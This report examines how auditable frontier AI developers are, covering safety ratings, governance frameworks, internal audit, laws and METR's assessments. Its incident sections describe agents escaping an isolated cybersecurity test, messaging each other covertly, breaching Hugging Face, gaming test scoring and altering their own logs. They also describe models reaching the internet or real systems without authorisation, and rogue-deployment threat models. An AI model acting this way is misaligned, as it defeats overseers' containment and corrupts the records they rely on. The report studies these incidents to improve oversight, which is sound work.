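The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The numbers in the table run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

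| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | D | No |
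| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only a hundredth of a point. Companies with better processes may be more willing to answer questions about them, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the indicators. xAI didn't answer this time, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had other complaints about xAI, including that they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Outside reviewers can't easily tell whether a company has no safety team or just hasn't disclosed one.

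The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and must assume companies' official reports are truthful. Its grades therefore measure disclosure as much as practice. They are better evidence about a company that publishes a lot, because reviewers can at least find faults in what it published. An F is a good reason to demand records from a company that discloses nothing, but it is weak evidence that the records don't exist.

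The index also covers little of what an auditor would ask first. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. One of the ten information-sharing indicators concerns a policy opinion, namely whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. None of the 37 indicators directly covers how long staff keep the logs or whether they can say which checkpoint they tested, so a developer could do well on the index and still be unable to reconstruct its own biological-weapons test.

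The written comments are more useful here than the grades. The Future of Life Institute reports that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. It advises Meta to set up a way to audit its safety framework, the document in which a developer commits to test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. An auditor checking whether a company followed its policy in March therefore needs the version that applied then, since the current one may be easier to satisfy.

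OpenAI came first in risk assessment, with a C+, because it tested for a broad range of dangers and worked with many outside testers. A month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. The escape doesn't make the grade wrong, because a company can run many tests without running them securely. OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes internal monitoring and control. But a buyer who read only the risk assessment grade would not have learned whether OpenAI ran its tests securely.

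Researchers have checked how consistent software assessments are, but outsiders cannot do the same for these grades because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. For example, they cannot tell whether two reviewers gave Anthropic the same grade or a B and a C.

SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, publishes a separate rating of the companies' safety frameworks, which it updated in July 2026. The rating covers how each framework identifies risks, analyses them against measurable thresholds, commits the company to address them, and assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute used these indicators and SaferAI's evidence for its own safety-framework grades, though its own reviewers did the scoring. Any agreement between the two ratings is therefore only modest confirmation, as it was when software assessors rated the same evidence.

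Even a good framework is only a plan, so a B- doesn't mean that the company followed it.

### What OpenAI says about its own process

OpenAI has published several accounts of how it makes safety decisions. These are self-reported, but they are specific enough for an auditor to test.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An auditor would therefore know to ask for the group's recommendation, leadership's reply and the committee's minutes. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group. For an audit, it matters more that overruling the group leaves a record, because an auditor can then report how often it happens.

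OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the European Union, assigns legal responsibility to two subsidiaries. One is responsible for compliance in the United States. The other, in Ireland, is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its board oversees the risks there. A regulator would therefore know which subsidiary to pursue, but an auditor who wanted to know who checks a test score before a release would have to consult other documents or ask the staff.

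The same framework commits OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is close to the "live" certification that Brundage and colleagues propose, and it would help an auditor a great deal, since she could check each condition to see whether the justification still held.

The commitment to keep these documents current is weaker. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model covered by EU law if something seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or further training that changes its abilities. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. People may keep using the older model, whose report could by then be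 more than six months old.

The decisions themselves are also hard to check. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical threats if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The company decides which tier a model has reached by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It describes its tiers for manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. Judgment is unavoidable with evidence this uncertain, and OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But an auditor can't recalculate a holistic judgment as she can a total, and she can establish who made it, when, and what evidence they had only as far as the company's records show.

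### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's controls change as a model moves from training to release. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The table's last column is an inference about what an auditor would need.

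| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards | Records an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | A full list of research jobs, matched to the monitoring logs |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own training to behave well, filters, monitoring | The review that let the model out of isolation, with the test results the reviewers saw |
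| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | The same training and filters, plus investigations of suspicious users | Proof that the released model and settings match the reviewed ones |

Some of these arrangements are signs of growing maturity. OpenAI has built a central system, the Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works at the level of the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a stop function into her program. Software appraisers in 1991 looked for the same change, from a habit of some engineers to a procedure that covered everyone.

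An auditor could test the 35-second figure by asking for a drill and timing it. A drill couldn't test the claim that OpenAI monitors every use of its frontier models in research, because she would have to check that no use had been missed. The Control Room might help with that, since a system that can stop every research job presumably needs a list of every job, which she could compare with the monitoring logs.

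There is also some indirect evidence of reproducibility. Before staff can use a new model outside the isolated environments, OpenAI replays records of employees' real work with its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the model behaves in the same situations. This requires keeping the records in a form that a model can run through again. Models in internal use also get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public product, which reduces the risk that an auditor tests a different configuration from the one staff use.

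Research remains the hardest stage to audit. OpenAI says that research may use far larger setups than the public gets, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. It also says that during training a model takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. At that scale, the logs are the only evidence of most of what happened.

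OpenAI's recommendations go further. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a complete argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Airlines and nuclear plants already use such documents.

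A good safety case would make an auditor's job much easier, because each step of the argument is a specific claim she can check. If one step is "no agent in this run can reach the internet", she can try to reach the internet from inside the run. But OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, and was still working on a framework to codify its practices. A safety case also depends on the records it cites, so a step that relies on a missing log is unsupported.

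### Errors that OpenAI disclosed

Developers sometimes admit that a test or training run didn't happen the way they intended. These admissions are the industry's closest equivalent to the restatements that financial researchers use.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But according to 日本時事新聞, the agents left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that stores software packages. They also reached the internet through that service, and got into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face.

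The package service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. This order suggests that OpenAI noticed the problem because the service failed, rather than through a monitor built to catch escapes. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

The incident weakened OpenAI's claim that its test environments contained its models, and it also cast doubt on the test results. A score from an agent that could read other agents' notes may not show what one agent can do alone. An evaluator who received only the scores would have had no reason to suspect this, and would have needed the network logs or someone who knew about the message board to find out.

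The second error came on September 20, when an agent was being trained on tasks that involved searching for information. Training environments were meant to be offline, but staff had misconfigured the system that translates internet names into addresses. The agent used the error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

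OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes, and a person started looking three minutes later, but the job kept running until two and a half hours had passed. Detection was much better than in July, and most of the delay came after someone knew something was wrong. The 35-second stopping time that OpenAI now advertises wouldn't necessarily have helped, since it is measured from the order to stop. A more relevant change is that the system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

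This error weakened the claim that frontier training happens offline, and it may also have affected the training. If the chatbot's answers helped the agent succeed, OpenAI rewarded the agent for finding a way out of the offline environment. An auditor judging the finished model's honesty would want to know that, but might not be able to tell from the model's answers.

| Error | What staff intended | How it came to light | Claims it weakened |
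|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, cybersecurity test | Each agent works alone and offline | A shared service broke down | That the test contained the models, and that scores reflect one agent's ability |
| September 2026, training on search tasks | The agent trains offline | Automatic monitoring, within 15 minutes | That training is isolated, and possibly that its rewards taught what staff wanted |

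OpenAI has disclosed other cases, including one in which a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics site to obtain data. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company says it also searches for such incidents without waiting for a proposal.

These disclosures are evidence both for and against the maturity of OpenAI's processes. The company was running a hazardous test without knowing that its agents could talk to each other, which is a serious lapse. But it could later reconstruct the route the agents took, and for September it could give the timing almost to the minute. A company at the lowest level of maturity couldn't have done that. However, this evidence is subject to a selection effect, because a company can only publish a detailed account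 of an incident it managed to reconstruct.

A developer that discloses no errors may have made none, missed them or kept quiet about them. Its silence shouldn't reassure an auditor much, as with the clean control reports that Rice and Weber studied. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated the July incident independently, so outsiders don't depend only on OpenAI's account of it.

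### A former employee's account

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

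Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's criticism of OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems that turn up. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing with the models' abilities. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but this doesn't address his argument, since a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have larger failures each time.

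Robinson was unusually well placed to judge because he oversaw the documents that an outside auditor would start with. In these accounts, he criticizes OpenAI's speed and culture but doesn't accuse it of publishing false reports or losing its records. An auditor would mainly learn from his criticism about the conditions under which staff wrote the reports, which Brundage and colleagues say she needs to know to decide how far to trust the reports. It is also one person's view, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees.

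An auditor could test part of Robinson's criticism by comparing the dates of the last completed safety test, the review and the release for each of the 12 launches. If reviewers regularly had a day to read results that took a month to produce, Robinson is right about the lack of room for care, whatever the reports contain. If they had weeks, his criticism would need other support.

Robinson also mentioned that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Written records matter more at such a company than at an older one. An accountant who can't find a document can often ask someone who was there, but when few people have stayed even four years, the engineer who ran a test is likely to have left. Ratings won't capture much of this. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

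### Internal audit

An internal audit team could supply some of what outside auditors lack. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses the term in its narrow corporate governance sense, to mean a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. The team reports to the board of directors instead of to senior managers. He places it in the "three lines" model, which many listed companies use. The people who build the product are the first line and manage its risks day to day. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance are the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two.

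Schuett argues that such a team could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He cites studies in other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. As with software maturity, these links don't prove cause and effect.

He acknowledges that internal audit slows the company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as its members' ability to recognise a bad practice. The last drawback may be the most serious at an AI developer, because few internal auditors would notice that a safety test was badly designed.

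*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sets out the practical choices and distinguishes three levels at which a team could work.

| Level | What the team examines | How quickly its findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether filters and refusals work | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Logging, access controls, monitoring, incident response | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
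| Governance | Who decides, who can object, who can override | Slowly | Low | Low |

According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, findings about systems and governance should last longer than findings about models because companies change their systems and governance less often. That is probably true of ordinary companies, but the advantage may be smaller than the paper suggests for AI developers, at least while they are still building their controls. OpenAI staff, for example, rebuilt the research systems within months of the July incident, so a June report on their logging and isolation would have been out of date by the autumn.

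The paper's figures also show why annual audits are too slow. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer that audits once a year will release about three between audits. Alternatives include quarterly reviews, quick reviews after particular events, and continuous auditing. More frequent audits take up more of the safety staff's time, a problem the Marine Corps also had.

The paper describes advantages to having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The executive can see the most sensitive material, while the specialists can get access in stages or read documents in a closed environment that prevents copying. This arrangement also partly addresses Schuett's concern about expertise.

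Internal auditors would help an external auditor most by collecting evidence as managers make decisions. They are already there, so they could copy the test results before a decision, note which checkpoint staff used, and ask about missing logs while people still remember. The external auditor would still have to test the internal team's work, since its members depend on the company for their salaries. But checking a sample of notes made at the time is far easier than reconstructing a decision from memory.

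There is little public evidence that any leading developer has an internal audit team that covers catastrophic risks. Internal audit teams are standard at listed companies, so Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent) and Meta presumably have them for their accounts and general controls. Those teams may not examine safety tests, and the Future of Life Institute still recommended an independent audit to Google DeepMind in July 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions a chief compliance officer and continuing legal and compliance reviews, which belong to the second line, but it doesn't mention a third line (internal audit).

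### Certificates

Developers do pay for outside checks on narrower matters. OpenAI says that it is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that auditors examine its security controls under SOC 2 Type II, an American scheme that tests whether controls worked over a period of time. Both are useful evidence of security practices, such as restricting and logging access to model weights, but neither covers the quality of the company's safety tests.

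ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Like CMMI's AI maturity model, it concerns the organisation's processes, so a certificate doesn't establish that a model is safe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. OpenAI states in its framework only that the standard informs its approach, which a company can say without meeting any of the standard's requirements or letting anyone check.

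An auditor should read a certificate the way careful buyers read CMMI ratings, by asking which parts of the company the certifier examined and whether they included research, where the July and September errors happened. A certificate that covers the public product and its customer data may be accurate but have no bearing on an agent in a training run.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* concluded in December 2025 that outside checks increased confidence in particular technical claims, but found little evidence that anyone checked company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. The checks mostly left out companies' internal use of powerful models before release.

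### What the law makes developers record

Legal duties could fill some of these gaps, because a developer that has to keep a record for a regulator can also show it to an auditor.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. EU officials can ask to see it, according to CIO Dive's summary of the rules. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice must also define and document who is responsible for assessing how well they identify, reduce and monitor the most serious risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. They can give this job to internal auditors, outside auditors or someone else. The code also requires them to keep the main documents for at least ten years, far longer than any frontier model has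 been in use so far.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If a developer redacts part of a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. The main benefit for auditors is that the framework gives them criteria to audit against, and because it has a publication date, the developer can't easily rewrite those criteria quietly afterwards. OpenAI has said it will publish significant changes to its framework, with the reasons for them, within 30 days.

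Neither law guarantees the records an auditor would need to repeat a test. A developer can satisfy a duty to publish with a summary of results that doesn't name the checkpoint, the exact prompts or the number of attempts. New York's legislature came closer in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records while they deployed the model and for five years afterward. But the governor signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it more in line with California's law, which has no such duty, so the replication requirement may not have survived.

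| Law or code | Records that help an auditor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | Whether the detail is enough to rerun a test |
| EU code of practice | Documented responsibility for checking risk management; documents kept for ten years | Who does the checking; it binds only companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and a report on each new frontier model | The logs and test records behind the reports |
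| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Test records detailed enough for replication | Whether the duty outlasted the amendments |

The laws also apply most clearly to models that companies release. OpenAI says that its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The model behind most of the July breach was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The legal duty to document is least certain for such models, even though the breach showed why that documentation matters.

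OpenAI assesses its framework at least once a year, and has promised to write a plan to fix any failure to follow the European code. An auditor could ask for any such plan. If the company found no failures in a year that included the events of July and September, the auditor would have reason to doubt the assessment.

Even the wording that New York first adopted would not have ensured that an auditor could repeat a developer's test. It covered the test's procedure and results but did not require the developer to keep the model. If the developer had deleted the checkpoint it tested, an auditor with every prompt, setting and score could repeat the test only on a different model.

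## External assessments of AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders who have tried to use a developer's records provide the most direct evidence of how far those records limit what outsiders can establish. Most of this evidence so far comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and assesses the risks of developing them. METR usually states what it couldn't check and why, so readers can see whether missing records, refused access or something else limited its assessment.

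METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three needed nothing from the developers because they covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, that anyone can download and run. DeepSeek got an F in the AI Safety Index, but METR could still measure what its models can do. METR couldn't learn how DeepSeek tests its models or uses them internally by running them.

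### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

In August 2025 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which it had tested before release. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or committing sabotage.

METR couldn't reach this conclusion from tests alone, because OpenAI might have trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm an "assurance checklist" of facts about the model and its training. The value of OpenAI's answers depends on how it got them. An engineer who searches the training records before answering provides much better evidence than one who asks two colleagues, but both answers look the same on a checklist.

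METR's Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that the published report left out some of the checklist's details and wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI six days before publication. He said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Sato also had to clarify that METR had tested the gpt-5-thinking version of GPT-5, and he agreed that the report should have specified this. OpenAI's own document about the model was clearer on this point than METR's report.

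### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

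METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. This conclusion is mainly about what agents could do, so METR could support it by testing models and learning about safeguards. To claim that no rogue deployment had happened, METR would have needed complete logs of internal use at all four companies.

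The limits METR describes in its summary come from the terms of the exercise. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings, readers would not know. Companies could also redact or anonymize private information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

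METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It didn't object to many redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Better record-keeping by the companies would not solve any of these problems.

### Six days at OpenAI

Records mattered most after the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits in July and August, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

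They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether the agents tried to hide what they did. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and how training had produced the behavior.

The team couldn't test the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigation therefore had to rely on interviews with nine OpenAI researchers and on two sets of records:

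- a copy of the storage area that the agents used as a message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning

The team used these records to establish that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. Nobody could have established any of this if OpenAI had kept only the test scores. If it had kept the actions but not the reasoning, the team could have described the attack but would have had to guess at the motive.

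OpenAI had selected the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which made them a poor basis for counting anything. After METR pointed out in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. OpenAI could fix the problem within weeks because it had kept the logs, without which its willingness to help would have been much less useful.

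METR's team then tested whether the new set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The team concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This method can reveal missing transcripts because it starts from a separate record, whereas the Marine Corps' auditors traced items forward from the ledger.

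The records still had gaps.

| Gap | Cause | What the team did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts didn't give the time of each action | OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times with the time and computing available | Estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved |
| Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity | Partly resets of the software containers in which the agents ran | Estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
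| Messages from before July 6 were gone | OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the storage service, which erased them | Read one earlier transcript and accepted OpenAI's word that no critical steps were missing |
| Some messages weren't on the board | Agents also used other channels | Scanned the transcripts and judged that these were a small minority |
| More than 7% of transcripts contained false entries | Agents were experimenting with ways to alter their own logs | Found only small, obvious cases, but couldn't rule out others |

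The erased messages are the clearest example of a process failure. OpenAI was already treating the matter as a security incident. A copy made before the switch would have preserved the evidence. Without one, the team had to rely on the company's assurance about part of the period it was investigating.

The false entries are a newer kind of problem, in which the subject of a record can alter it. The agents had also gained control of the system that held the message board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. In October, METR argued that companies should treat such logging tools as security-critical infrastructure (*Updates*). Good record-keeping by staff therefore isn't enough if the agents under investigation can edit the records.

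The records were also too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (words or parts of words). Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that they were lying. Better logs would not have solved this problem, because the team already had more evidence than it could reliably analyse.

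### A request that exposed a fourth incident

METR's requests for records also helped Anthropic discover a mistake of its own. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

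Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while collecting files for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

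Anthropic had kept the logs but apparently had no reliable list of the tests with internet access. An assessor who received the original 141,000 transcripts would have had detailed records of only some of those tests. Anthropic missed the gap in its first search and found it later while preparing for outside scrutiny. This is good evidence that audits can improve a company's processes, although Anthropic might eventually have found the gap anyway.

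### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has argued in published reports that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. How much METR could check depended largely on what Anthropic shared. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR still warned that its own review practices wouldn't be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

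In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, but it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", a small clerical error that a second person could have caught.

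METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Like an accountant's substantive testing, METR's assessment supports the weak thesis that immature processes only add work for the auditor, at least for claims about what a released model can do.

The February report also depended heavily on private evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

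Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in this position can judge whether an argument follows from the evidence it cites, but not whether the company described that evidence correctly. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

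METR had much more information when it reviewed another section of the August report, on the risks of automating AI research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

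*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, the company said that AI had sped up the work a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Privately, it put the speedup at just under two times and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's records were good enough to reveal the difference between its public and private accounts, but an outsider needed access to those records to find it.

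### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

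METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa explains that one useful record was the date each model became available to most employees. Public launch dates would have left out a model that Anthropic never released, but with the internal dates METR could put it on the same timeline as the public models.

METR estimated that Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

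Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Rerunning the same tests on saved checkpoints of the old models could help check the first explanation. Better records wouldn't resolve the second, because it concerns what benchmarks measure.

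This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about the same point. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in this assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already reached that point. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Even with perfect records, an auditor could struggle to determine whether Anthropic has met it, because the answer depends on which benchmarks and earlier period are used for comparison.

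The public saw little of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of how quickly its training methods were improving. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern with this kind of information. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its judgment.

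Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company might drop such a check because nobody has tracked the division properly, which would be a problem of process maturity, but it might also do so because the answer is embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

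### The limits, sorted by cause

The table sorts the main limits METR described. The last column is a judgment about whether better processes at the developer would have removed each one.

| Cause | Assessment | Limit | Would better processes have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or poor records | Hugging Face incident | Missing times, and gaps in most transcripts | Yes |
| Missing or poor records | Hugging Face incident | Early messages erased | Yes |
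| Missing or poor records | Hugging Face incident | Agents altered some logs and may have altered more | Yes, if agents couldn't reach the logs |
| Missing or poor records | Hugging Face incident | Some messages sent through other channels | Partly |
| Missing or poor records | February risk report | A small survey with a miscounted answer | Yes |
| Refused or limited access | Hugging Face incident | No use of the main model, no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and several topics out of scope | No |
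| Refused or limited access | October review | Only Anthropic's own report to work from | No |
| Refused or limited access | Anthropic's research speed | Check of computing use dropped, and other requests open to refusal | Unknown |
| Redaction | GPT-5 | Parts of the checklist and of the model's reasoning | No |
| Redaction | Four companies | Supporting details removed, sometimes without notice | No |
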